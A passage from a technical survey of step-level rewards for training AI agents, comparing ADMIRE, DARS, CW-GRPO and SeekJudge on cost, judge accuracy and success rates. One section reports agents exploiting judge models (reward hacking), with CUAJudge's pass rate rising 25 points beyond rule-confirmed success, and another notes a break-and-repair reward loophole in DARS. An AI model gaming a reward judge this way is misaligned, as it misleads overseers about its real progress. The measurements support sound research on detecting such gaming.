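On AndroidWorld, ADMIRE beats the outcome reward by about five tasks. The improvement is probably real, since a smaller model gained a similar amount and ADMIRE also did better on ALFWorld and a simulated shop. It beats human-written milestones by only about three tasks, and the human-written ones did better on MobileMiniWob++. Adaptive milestones may therefore be useful mainly because people don't have to write them.

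Matching milestones with Sentence-BERT is also fast. On 500 pairs of milestones and actions that people had labelled, it took 11 seconds and was right 81.3% of the time, while GPT-4o took 780 seconds and was right 85.4%. In training, ADMIRE increased the average time per epoch by 12.7%, from 167 to 188 seconds, whereas asking GPT-4o to judge every step increased it by 132.8%.

ADMIRE's delay costs roughly 0.02 cents per step and the judge's delay roughly 0.23 cents, assuming that an epoch is one training round, every attempt uses all 20 steps, and an A800 costs as much as an H100. Each round had 32 attempts of at most 20 steps and used eight Nvidia A800 GPUs. Shorter attempts would raise both figures, which exclude GPT-4o's fees.

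ADMIRE still depends on the final check, and it can't create milestones for a task until the agent has succeeded at least once. It had milestones for 83.8% of tasks by epoch 100 and 92.7% by the end of training. The agent most needed help on the remaining tasks. A developer could write the first milestones for these by hand or take them from a stronger model. Zheng and colleagues found that milestones from the 7-billion-parameter model also helped a smaller one.

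Another weakness is that ADMIRE compares descriptions of actions instead of inspecting the phone's state. An agent might describe a tap on "Add" but hit "Delete", and the description would still match the milestone. A state test would show that no contact had been added, but a developer would have to write one for each milestone.

### Checks that break or give the wrong answer

A check may need updating after it is first written. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeekJudge* that a check often reads an application's internal data or screen layout, so each application needs its own code, and a new version of the application can break the check. On a live website, the correct answer may also change. For example, a check for the name of a company's chief executive becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one.

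Such changes make the original work more expensive per step. If a $1,000 task stops working after two training runs instead of five, its cost rises from 6.25 to 15.6 cents per step. A fixed copy of the website avoids this problem, which is one reason to pay $20,000 for it, but the agent then trains on an increasingly outdated version.

Checks can also be wrong from the start. Wan and colleagues had a judge model assess about 1,000 attempts that programmatic rules had already scored, and the verdicts differed on 71. A person reviewed those cases without knowing which method had produced each verdict, and agreed with the judge model in 48 cases and with the rules in 23.

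The two methods agreed on about 93% of attempts, so this doesn't mean that rules are usually wrong. The 48 cases suggest an error rate of around 5%, and the true rate could be higher because the review didn't cover attempts on which both methods made the same mistake. These errors still matter because developers often treat the rule as the correct answer when they evaluate a judge. Wan and colleagues went on to train agents on judge scores instead of rules.

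The errors can be much more common on other tasks. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent attempts with human verdicts, rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that people considered successful, probably because the rules' writers didn't foresee every acceptable answer. When a rule accepted an attempt, people agreed 83.8% of the time.

A check that wrongly rejects a valid solution will reject it every time, so these errors don't average out over more attempts. Milestones can make the problem worse. If the check rejects a valid attempt, ADMIRE would treat it as a failure and learn no milestones from it. The attempt's steps would get credit only where they follow a route that the check accepts.

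## A text judge: one model call per trajectory in DARS

A judge model can score an agent's steps without a separate program for every task. Its input is a written record of the attempt, so it works best where actions and results are text. Dependency-aware reward shaping (DARS), which Chen and colleagues compared with GiGPO, calls the judge once at the end of each trajectory and converts its marks into step-level rewards with a fixed formula.

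### From marks to rewards

The developers first describe each family of tasks as a set of conditions, some of which depend on others. In ALFWorld, the agent has to find the right object, pick it up, heat, cool or clean it if necessary, and put it in the right place. Each condition depends on the one before. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the colour only matters if the product is the right type, while the price limit is independent.

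After the attempt, the judge receives the task, the actions, the environment's responses and the outcome. It lists the conditions for this particular task and marks which ones each step verified, broke or repaired. It never gives a number. Code then processes the marks in order:

1. A condition counts once a step verifies it and stops counting if a later step breaks it.
2. A repair removes the error, but the condition counts again only when a step verifies it, which can be the same step.
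3. A verified condition has a weight of 1 unless one of its prerequisites is broken. In that case its weight is e^(−λ*d*), where *d* is the number of links to the nearest broken prerequisite and λ is normally 1.
4. The potential is the sum of the weights of the verified conditions, divided by the total number of conditions.
5. A step's reward is the change in the potential, which most runs limit to between −0.3 and +0.3.

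Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four conditions, where the third depends on the first two and the fourth on the third. In a hotel booking, these could be the right dates (A), the right city (B), a suitable hotel (C) and a confirmed room (D). Suppose the agent meets all four and then changes to the wrong dates. The city is still right, but the hotel and the room are now doubtful. With λ = 1, the potential falls from 1 to (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) / 4, or about 0.38.

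| Event | A | B | C | D | Potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions verified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| The agent enters the wrong dates | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.30 |
| It clears them (repair) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| It enters the right dates (verification) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

The three rewards would add up to zero without the limit (−0.62, +0.37 and +0.25), but with it they add up to +0.25, so an agent could in principle gain reward by breaking something and fixing it in two steps. In three ALFWorld runs, such cycles appeared in only 1.2–1.5% of trajectories and did not become steadily more common. The agents don't seem to have learned to exploit this, though they might with longer training.

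In one recorded WebShop attempt, the agent had to buy a bronze vanity light for under $110. It opened a suitable one at $77.99, left the page, searched again, returned to the same product and bought it. An outcome reward gives all six actions the same credit, whereas DARS gave −0.3 for leaving and +0.3 for returning.

### What the calls cost

An ALFWorld record is about 7,000 tokens long, and the judge's answer is 110 to 1,200. Each update uses 128 trajectories, so the judge reads about 0.9 million tokens and writes 0.2 million. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $0.20 per update, or $40 for a run of 200 updates. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens at its release in April, according to Apidog's *deepseek v4 api pricing*. At these prices, an update costs $0.18, which is consistent with their estimate.

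That is 0.16 cents per trajectory, or 0.003 cents per step at 50 steps, about a thirtieth of the working estimate for running the environment.

The actual cost of the $40 run was probably much lower. In runs with the smaller ALFWorld agent, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the judge read only failed attempts, so calls fell from about 116 to 14 per update as the agent improved. The drawback is that successful attempts then get no step-level rewards, so training still reinforces their wasted steps.

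Generating the attempts takes about 75% of the time in each update. In the 500-update runs, an update took 340–420 seconds with DARS and 270–400 seconds with GiGPO. Other jobs shared the machines and the judge's endpoint, so the difference is approximate.

Waiting on a slow endpoint can cost far more than the calls themselves. In an earlier experiment, training waited for the judge, which handled eight calls at a time on a congested service. An update took 1,259 seconds, about 750 more than the normal 510 or so. Each H100 left idle for those 750 seconds costs about 61 cents, three times the judge's fee for the whole update. Even at the usual 16 seconds per call, 128 calls in batches of eight would take more than four minutes.

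DARS also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the judge, using 23,498 of the judge's annotations, which would cost about $37 at 0.16 cents each. With the small judge, an update took 506 seconds and the agent reached 92.2% success, compared with 512 seconds and 89.1% with the API judge. The difference in success is within the noise.

Running the small judge locally is cheaper than using the API only if several training runs share it. One H100 can handle 61–109 ALFWorld records per minute, which costs 0.05–0.08 cents per record when the GPU is fully busy. But 128 records occupy it for only one or two minutes of an eight-minute update, and renting it for the whole update costs 41 cents, twice the API bill. A local judge also avoids the API's rate limits and congestion.

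*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reports an even lower cost for another way to use failed attempts. In one example, an agent had to list the user's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, but none met that condition. AgentHER rewrites the task as a request for all the open issues, which turns the attempt into a correct training example. GPT-4o-mini classifies the failure, extracts what the agent achieved and writes the new task, in 3.27 calls on average.

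The API calls for 3,000 trajectories cost $1.78, or about 0.06 cents each, after discounts that roughly halve the list price. Each call reads only 1,800–2,700 tokens and produces a new task description rather than a score for each step. The API figures are more reliable than the GPU costs Ding also reports. Ding gives $4.20 for fine-tuning, but 4.4 hours on eight GPUs at $1.05 an hour each comes to about $37.

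### Do the step rewards help?

The table compares success rates in runs that used one judge call per trajectory. The search agents had 7 billion parameters and answered questions that did not appear in training.

| Task and agent size | GiGPO | DARS |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion, 200 updates | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion, 500 updates | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion, 500 updates | 98.1% | 98.6% |
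| WebShop, 1.5 billion, 150 updates | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| WebShop, 7 billion, 250 updates | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Search questions | 39.5% | 41.6% |

The 10-point gain depends partly on when in training the methods are compared. In the longer run, GiGPO reached 90.2% after 200 updates and then got worse, while DARS kept improving. The comparison also used only one training run per method, and another run might produce a smaller gap.

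Even with the extra time, 400 DARS updates take 38–47 hours at the measured speeds, about as long as 500 GiGPO updates (38–56 hours). After those 400 updates, DARS had reached 93.4%, above GiGPO's best recorded result, for at most $80 in API fees, so the judge looks well worth its price on this task.

The evidence from WebShop is weaker. Chen and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter agent already trained with GiGPO and continued training it with DARS, which raised success by 4.2 points. Continuing with GiGPO for the same number of updates raised it by 2.8, so DARS added only about 1.5 points. These runs also used a larger local judge that read the attempt turn by turn, so the figure of one call per trajectory doesn't apply to them.

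The formula seems to matter as much as the judge. When the researchers stopped reducing the weight of conditions with broken prerequisites, ALFWorld success fell from 92.0% to 86.0% for the smaller agent and from 98.6% to 95.2% for the larger one. In WebShop, they replaced the real dependencies with a chain that followed the order of the agent's actions, so an early mistake reduced the credit for later work that didn't depend on it. Success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%.

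In a simpler earlier version, the same judge model found the first mistake in each failed attempt, and every step before that mistake received credit. This version beat GiGPO by 3.2 points on ALFWorld but lowered the WebShop task score by 42 points, because agents received credit for browsing without buying anything. On search questions, success fell to zero, and 96% of attempts never gave an answer.

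DARS can fail in a similar way. When its dependency rewards were the only step-level signal on search questions, the agent eventually made three searches for every question and answered none correctly. The table's result for search questions required additional rewards for committing to an answer. A judge that needs only one model call per trajectory therefore still needs careful design for each kind of task, even if nobody has to write a check for each individual task.

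The judge's marks also contain errors. Six reviewers examined 54 annotations, mostly of difficult cases, and found 63% correct, 22% with a minor error and 15% with a major one. When the judge annotated 1,000 failed attempts twice, its two sets of marks agreed fairly well on which steps verified a condition (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on repairs (0.59). Training can evidently still work with some errors of this kind, at least on ALFWorld.

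### CW-GRPO: a judge call for every search

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses CW-GRPO to train agents that answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. A judge scores each search round separately. It reads the attempt up to that round and checks whether the search found new, relevant evidence and whether the agent's reasoning was sound. A round counts only if it passes both checks.

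In a successful attempt, the trainer moves the outcome advantage onto the rounds that count. If two of four rounds count, those two each receive twice the normal advantage and the others receive none. In a failed attempt, every round keeps the same advantage, since a search may find nothing simply because the fact isn't in the database.

CW-GRPO modestly raised accuracy on 400 hard questions, from 29.9% to 31.4% for an 8-billion-parameter agent and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a smaller one. The judge, which used a lot of compute, agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 97 rounds, all from successful attempts.

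Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four for ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues describe this as about 33% more wall-clock time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. The judge's GPU accounts for half of that increase, and the other half comes from the four training GPUs running 2.9 hours longer.

If all five GPUs were H100s, the judge added about $69 to the run. The successful attempts contained about 15,800 search rounds, so the judge cost about 0.44 cents for each round whose score could affect training, more than a hundred times the DARS cost per step. The number of calls explains only part of this gap, because the two systems use different judges and hardware, and CW-GRPO's judge must also write an analysis before it scores a round.

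### Why one call is cheaper than fifty

A judge that scores every step separately has to read the earlier steps again each time. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a paper on finding the mistake in a failed attempt, gives the number of input tokens for both approaches:

one call for the whole attempt = *C* + *nT*

one call per step = *nC* + *T* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

*C* is the length of the instructions and the task, *T* is the average length of a step, and *n* is the number of steps. The cost of a single call grows in proportion to the length of the attempt, while the cost of separate calls grows roughly with the square of that length. The table assumes 1,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 tokens per step, so a 50-step attempt has about 100,000 tokens, which is plausible for a coding task.

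| Steps | One call | One call per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25,000 tokens | 168,000 tokens | 7 |
| 50 | 101,000 tokens | 2.6 million tokens | 26 |
| 200 | 401,000 tokens | 40.4 million tokens | 101 |

At DeepSeek-V4-Flash's April price, reading the 50-step attempt once costs 1.4 cents, or 0.03 cents per step. Making a separate call for each step costs 36 cents, or 0.7 cents per step, which is more than the rough GPU cost of 0.5 cents per step in the DeepSWE run.

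Caching can remove most of this difference. The server stores its processed copy of earlier text, so the next call has to process only the new text. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measured the extra tokens the scoring model had to process to score one agent step, and found that caching reduced them from about 7,600–8,900 to 33–75.

Providers still charge for cached text. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists $0.007 to $0.014 per million cached tokens, depending on the time of day. At these rates and the April price for new text, the 50 separate calls cost 3.2 to 4.9 cents, two to three and a half times as much as the single call. Caching saves money only if the server still holds the record when the next call arrives.

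But caching doesn't shorten the judge's answers. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a reasoning model wrote about 3,000 tokens for each critique of a maths solution, while a small model wrote 175. Fifty critiques of 3,000 tokens would cost another 4.2 cents at DeepSeek's price. The DARS judge covers a whole ALFWorld attempt in at most about 1,200 tokens, which cost 0.03 cents.

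Waiting until the end also lets the judge see how each action turned out and lets the system skip attempts that the trainer discards. Separate calls make more sense when the score has to arrive before the agent continues. For this reason, the judge in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judged agent steps, sees only what the agent could see at the time. Judge calls take about 1–3 seconds on average in *MCAIR* (2026), so an agent that waited for a score after each of 50 steps would wait about 50–150 seconds in total.

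If a developer only needs to find the most important mistake, a binary search is a cheaper compromise. The judge reads the whole attempt, chooses the half that contains the mistake, and repeats this on that half until one step remains. For 50 steps, this takes six calls and about twice as many tokens as reading the attempt once, but it doesn't score every step.

Very long attempts also cause problems for a single call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts up to a million tokens, enough for almost 500 steps of 2,000 tokens, but the answer needs an entry for every step, so it gets longer too. When Chen and colleagues let the judge reason before answering, it used up its 4,000-token limit on 17% of attempts, and on up to 47% of the longest ones. They solved this by turning reasoning off.

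With a separate call for each step, a developer can limit the number of input tokens by leaving out old steps. The scoring method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) drops the oldest steps once the input exceeds 8,192 tokens. Fifty calls would then use at most about 410,000 tokens instead of 2.6 million, but if each step were 2,000 tokens long, the input would include only the latest three. In the date-parser task, the judge's input for scoring the failed tests at step 50 would no longer include the line that the agent deleted at step 31.

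## A judge that reads screenshots: SeekJudge

DARS can judge an attempt with one call that takes little compute because ALFWorld and WebShop already describe everything in text. An agent that operates a desktop or phone produces a series of screenshots instead, and its own account of its clicks may be wrong. Wan and colleagues built SeekJudge, a judge model for such agents that scores both the whole attempt and each step. They have published enough detail to separate most of its fixed and marginal costs.

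### Why screenshots are expensive to judge

Images use a lot of tokens. CUAJudge, one of the judges in Wan and colleagues' comparison, reads many screenshots in a single request. For an attempt with 52 images, its largest request is about 80,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 per image. Five such screenshots use more tokens than a complete ALFWorld record of 7,000 tokens.

A judge can save tokens by reading only the last few screenshots, but it may miss evidence it needs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model rates every screenshot against each success condition, and the judge examines only the most relevant ones for each condition.

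Extra screenshots can also make a judge less accurate. Wan and colleagues tested CUAJudge on 123 attempts in which a single screenshot settles the outcome. They always included that screenshot and gradually added others from the same attempt. The judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61. (F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of real positives it finds, and has a maximum of 100.) Adding noise images of the same token length did not lower the score, so the drop came from the content of the other screenshots rather than input length.

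Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, meaning the judge accepted more failed attempts. Accepting failures is bad in a reward because training then reinforces them.

CUAJudge ran on a small open model in this test, and stronger models may handle extra screenshots better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave four other models either the final screenshot alone or up to 48 reduced screenshots from the whole attempt. The larger set raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. The results are compatible because the extra screenshots often supplied missing evidence in the phone tests, whereas Wan and colleagues' judge already had the necessary evidence.

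### Four roles and one question at a time

SeekJudge separates finding the right screenshot from reading it. A single model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles. Suppose a desktop agent has to make the title on slide 2 red and save the file:

1. Ground reads the screenshot before each action, together with the raw command, such as a click at coordinates 128, 453. It records what the agent clicked, for example the red square in the colour menu.
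2. Condense compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines.
3. Seek reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the outcome, Seek picks a screenshot and sends a question about it, such as whether the title is red or orange.
4. Analyze receives only that question and that screenshot, and returns the answer as text.

Seek and Analyze can repeat for up to eight rounds. Each request contains at most two images, so the other screenshots can't distract the model from the relevant one.

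Seek then gives the attempt seven scores from 0 to 100 for qualities such as progress and the reliability of the evidence. A small statistical model combines these into one trajectory score. Seek also assigns each step to one of nine classes, and a fixed table maps each class to a step score.

| Class of step | Step score |
|---|---|
| Completes part of the task (milestone) | +0.15 |
| Picks the right option where the choice requires knowledge | +0.10 |
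| Corrects an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Ordinary step on the right path | 0 |
| Leaves the right path, ignores a warning or repeats an action pointlessly | −0.05 |
| Performs a wrong action or falsely claims completion | −0.15 |

The reward for the attempt is

reward = trajectory score + 2 × mean step score

Say an attempt has ten steps: two milestones, one wrong action, one correction and six ordinary steps. The step scores add up to 0.20, their mean is 0.02, and they raise the reward by 0.04. The scores can change the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction. Using the mean instead of the sum stops an agent from getting a higher reward just by taking more steps.

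In SeekJudge's default form, GRPO uses only this combined reward, so the step scores help rank whole attempts but don't assign credit to individual steps within an attempt.

### Fixed and marginal costs

To train SeekJudge, Wan and colleagues collected 11,094 recorded attempts from existing datasets and had larger models play the four roles. DeepSeek-V3.2 played Seek, and Gemini 3.0 Flash played the other three. The smaller model then learned to imitate them. A person labelled only about 20 attempts, which the developers used to tune the prompts.

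The fine-tuning took about 41 hours on eight RTX A6000 GPUs, or 328 GPU-hours. That would cost $968 at the H100 price, which is probably too high for this older and slower card. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, the larger models' fees would add about $1,100, for a total of roughly $2,100.

Each of Wan and colleagues' training runs had 4,800 attempts of at most 15 steps. Building the judge for just one such run would add a fixed cost of at least 2.9 cents per step. Spread over 100 updates, each with 512 attempts of 50 steps, the fixed cost would be only 0.08 cents per step. Wan and colleagues also used about 1,000 rule-scored attempts to calibrate the trajectory score for training, so this version still depended on some programmatic checks.

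The marginal cost depends on how many tokens the four roles process. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran SeekJudge's procedure with a general 9-billion-parameter model, which used about 205,000 tokens per attempt on attempts that averaged 20 steps. At Wan and colleagues' prices of $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, judging an attempt costs about 0.8 cents if nearly all the tokens are input and 1.2 cents if a tenth are output, or 0.04 to 0.06 cents per step.

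If token use grows in proportion to length, judging the 50-step reference attempt costs 2 to 3 cents. Per step, this is 13 to 20 times as much as DARS, but about half the working estimate for running the environment. Caching would lower this cost.

A developer who rents GPUs for the judge could easily pay more than one who buys tokens from a provider, because the low token prices depend on the provider keeping its GPUs busy with many customers' requests. Shang and colleagues' set-up judged 52 attempts per hour. If it ran on a single H100, each attempt would cost 5.7 cents, or 0.28 cents per step.

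Wan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, as a judge. On the same 43 attempts, it cost roughly 100 times as much as SeekJudge, which suggests around a dollar per attempt, or 5 cents per step. The comparison counts text already cached on SeekJudge's server as free, which favours SeekJudge, but this can't explain a hundredfold difference.

The Codex judge cost more than SeekJudge but was only modestly more accurate. On CUAStepBench, a set of 278 mostly difficult attempts with human labels for every step, its whole-attempt verdicts had an F1 of 77.9, compared with 74.2 for SeekJudge and 82.2 for a human expert who hadn't seen the labels. The Codex judge also returned no step labels.

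SeekJudge needs much less context than the other judges because it splits the work into many small requests. The table gives the largest single request for an attempt with 52 images and an extrapolated number of images that would fit within 128,000 tokens. *OS-Themis* (2026) describes a judge that uses several model roles to check milestones.

| Judge | Largest request at 52 images | Images within the limit |
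|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 12,000 tokens | about 700 |
| OS-Themis | 48,000 tokens | about 160 |
| CUAJudge | 80,000 tokens | about 90 |

A small context mainly allows the judge to handle longer attempts and run on GPUs with less memory. It doesn't keep total token use low, because the requests for one attempt still add up to about 205,000 tokens.

### Judging while the agent acts

SeekJudge's server runs Ground and Condense during the attempt, while the environment carries out later actions and the agent's GPUs are idle. This is possible because both use only the screenshots around one action. Only the final questions and scores have to wait until the attempt ends, so the next update is delayed less than if all the judging started then.

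This reduced the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, and the total time per round from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. The overhead is the time outside the agent's and environment's own work, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge. It fell most in Chrome, from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds.

The waiting probably costs more than the judge's tokens. If a round covers one step in each of the 64 parallel attempts, 18.3 seconds of waiting on eight GPUs costs about 0.19 cents per step at the H100 price. This assumption fits the reported run length of about a day. Overlapping lowers the waiting cost to 0.08 cents per step, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 cents for the tokens.

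Shang and colleagues used their own judge and instead scored each finished attempt in the background while the next one ran. Their system produced 87.9 attempts per hour, compared with 92.3 without a judge and 60.3 when each attempt had to wait for the previous score. This is simpler than judging during the attempt, but the trainer receives each score later, so the data may be more out of date when it uses them.

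### Does the judge train better agents?

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three groups of OSWorld tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. They compared SeekJudge with OSWorld's programmatic rules and two other judges. They also used the rules to measure success on separate test tasks, averaged over five points in training.

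| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic rules | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge beat the rules in five of the six settings, and by an average of 3.3 points across all six (standard error 1.15 points). The standard error reflects variation between repeated runs but not the choice of tasks, and each test set had only 12 to 23 tasks. The result is good evidence that SeekJudge can replace the rules on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it could do so on others.

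SeekJudge's win is surprising because the competing agents were trained with the same rules used to score the test. On the training tasks, the rules gave the best results. The larger agent reached 56% success, compared with 49% when trained with SeekJudge. The rule-trained agents may have learned habits that suited those particular tasks.

A more detailed comparison in one setting, the smaller agent in Impress, shows how much the step scores contributed.

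| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Programmatic rules, pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, trajectory score and mean step score | 38.8% |
| The same, plus a separate reward for each step | 40.3% |

Adding the mean step score raised success by 5.2 points over the trajectory score alone. But repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 5.2-point gain is a little under two of those larger standard deviations, and the gain over the simple pass-or-fail version is only about one. The step scores probably help, but this experiment is too noisy to show by how much.

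Rewarding each step separately appeared to work best in Impress, but the advantage did not extend to other tasks. This version gives each step the reward for the attempt plus twice its own step score. Compared with the default, success on the operating-system tasks fell by 10.0 points for one agent and rose by 10.3 for the other. On average, the smaller agent lost 3.4 points and the larger one stayed about the same.

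### Why the individual step scores are weak

SeekJudge often fails to identify the steps that went wrong. On CUAStepBench, it finds 33% of the errors, and 44.5% of the steps it marks as errors are errors, which gives it an F1 of 38 for errors.

About 500 of the 5,634 steps in this benchmark are errors. By these figures, SeekJudge finds about 165 of them and wrongly flags about 205 correct steps. It is therefore right about 90% of the time, but a judge that called every step correct would score roughly the same, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well a judge finds errors.

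This could explain why the mean works better than separate rewards, since random mistakes partly cancel when the system averages over an attempt. Larger models improve the labels somewhat. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as Seek and Gemini 3.0 Flash as Analyze, the F1 for errors is 45.7, and removing the question loop lowers it to 38.7.

To improve the step scores, Shang and colleagues built a judge that divides an attempt into groups of steps that share a subgoal, such as opening the settings page. It rates each action in light of the later actions in its group, then adjusts the score according to how much the group helped with the task. With a 27-billion-parameter model, it reached an F1 of 40.1 on the same benchmark, compared with 38.1 for SeekJudge in their test. With the same 9-billion-parameter model for both methods, it used 124,000 tokens per attempt, while SeekJudge used 205,000.

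They also added each judge's step scores to ordinary outcome rewards and trained agents on Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. The average success rate was 30.4% with outcome rewards alone, 31.4% with SeekJudge's step scores added and 34.5% with their own judge's. Repeated tests of the same trained agent varied by more than 5 points, so the one-point gain with SeekJudge is weak evidence that its scores helped.

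On the 65 tasks the agents hadn't trained on, success was 6.2% with or without SeekJudge's step scores. With Shang and colleagues' scores it was 9.2%, a gain of about two tasks. A better F1 may therefore lead to better training, but there is still little evidence for this.

### Reward hacking with three judges

When an agent learns to exploit a judge, the judge's pass rate rises faster than real success. Wan and colleagues checked for this by scoring every training attempt twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's rules. The table shows the rise in each pass rate over 75 updates for the 8-billion-parameter agent.

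| Judge | Rise according to judge | Rise according to rules | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

Five-sixths of the improvement in CUAJudge's scores did not appear in the rules' verdicts, so a developer who saw only the judge's scores would have greatly overestimated the agent's progress. OS-Themis had the smallest rise unmatched by the rules, but its pass rate was 16.9 percentage points below theirs from the start. It probably resisted exploitation partly by rejecting many successful attempts, which also gave the agent less to learn from.

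Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real progress, because the review of 71 disputed verdicts showed that programmatic rules also reject valid solutions. That can hardly account for 25 points. The runs were also short, and longer ones would give the agent more time to find weaknesses in the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it during long runs as an open problem.

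### Simpler judges for phone agents

A much simpler judge may be enough when a developer needs only an outcome reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 phone attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. Their own method sends the model up to 48 reduced screenshots and a list of actions in a single request for a verdict.

With GPT-5-mini, this simple judge was right 90.8% of the time and used 3,500 tokens per attempt. The closest competitor was right 90.6% of the time and used 21,900. WebJudge, which scores every screenshot in a separate call, was right 87.6% of the time and used 70,700. At the GPT-5-mini prices in Wan and colleagues' comparison, the simple judge costs about 0.2 cents per attempt if its answer takes 500 tokens. It suits phone attempts well because only 1.3% of them had more than 48 screenshots, but it doesn't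 score individual steps.

The programmatic rules worked better in training than every version of this judge, unlike in the SeekJudge experiments. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on easy AndroidWorld tasks and used the rules to measure its success. Accuracy in the table is agreement with human labels on AndroidWorld attempts.

| Reward | Accuracy | Best success on easy tasks |
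|---|---|---|
| Programmatic rules | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The order was the same on all 116 tasks. These results may differ from Wan and colleagues' because AndroidWorld's rules are unusually accurate, which leaves little for a judge to improve. Another possible reason is that the easy tasks included many that the agent had trained on, and the rules also did better on training tasks in the SeekJudge experiments. SeekJudge's finer scores are a less likely explanation, since even its pass-or-fail version did better than the rules in Impress.

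The type of error a judge makes may also matter. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but 93.7% of the attempts that GPT-5.2 accepted were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. At their best points in training, the agent trained with the GPT-5.2 judge outperformed the one trained with Qwen, which suggests that wrongly accepting failures does more harm than wrongly rejecting successes. By the end of training, however, the two agents had the same success rate on the full set of tasks.

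More consistent judging can be worth a higher price. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose developers replaced one overall verdict with a list of conditions, tied each condition to a particular screenshot, and judged every attempt five times. Success rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The developers made these three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the repeated judging contributed. Five passes with SeekJudge would cost 0.2 to 0.3 cents per step without caching.

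### What a screenshot leaves out

A judge that sees only screenshots can't tell whether a file contains the right data if the agent never opened it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a judge that can request an inspection of the live environment. The judge first lists the conditions for success. If the screenshots don't show whether one is met, a second model opens the relevant menu or file to check.

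On OSWorld, these inspections raised the trained judge's agreement with the programmatic rules from 74.1% to 82.0%. Across desktop, phone and web tasks, a trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the rules 74.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4, a larger model that could also request inspections but had no special training.

The average overhead can be low because most attempts don't require an inspection. During agent training, the judge triggered one in only about 4% of cases. With a limit of two rounds of 15 steps each, inspections add at most about 1.3 environment steps per attempt on average. Other designs inspect much more. A separate system with the same name, described in *VeriCUA* (2026), makes tens of tool and model calls per attempt, about ten times as many as a single-call judge.

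Inspections provide an outcome reward but are hard to extend to individual steps. Opening a menu or switching windows changes the environment, so an inspection after every action could disrupt the attempt. A developer could inspect a copy of the environment instead, but would have to save and restore its state at each step.

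## Estimating step values from rollouts: the two AgentPRM systems

Monte Carlo estimation scores a step by how often continuations from it succeed, whereas checks and judge models score it by what the agent has done so far. Suppose the agent has found the faulty line at step 12 of the date-parser task. The system restarts the agent from that point eight times, and six of the continuations pass the final tests, so the step's estimated value is 0.75. This method needs only the final tests, not a judge model or intermediate goals. Two systems, both called AgentPRM, avoid most of the compute needed for the continuations in different ways.

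### Continuations in mathematics

The best-known early version labelled steps in mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), one model writes a solution step by step, and another finishes it eight times from each step. A program compares the final answers with the correct one. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

- Soft estimation uses the share of continuations that succeed.
- Hard estimation gives the step a 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise.

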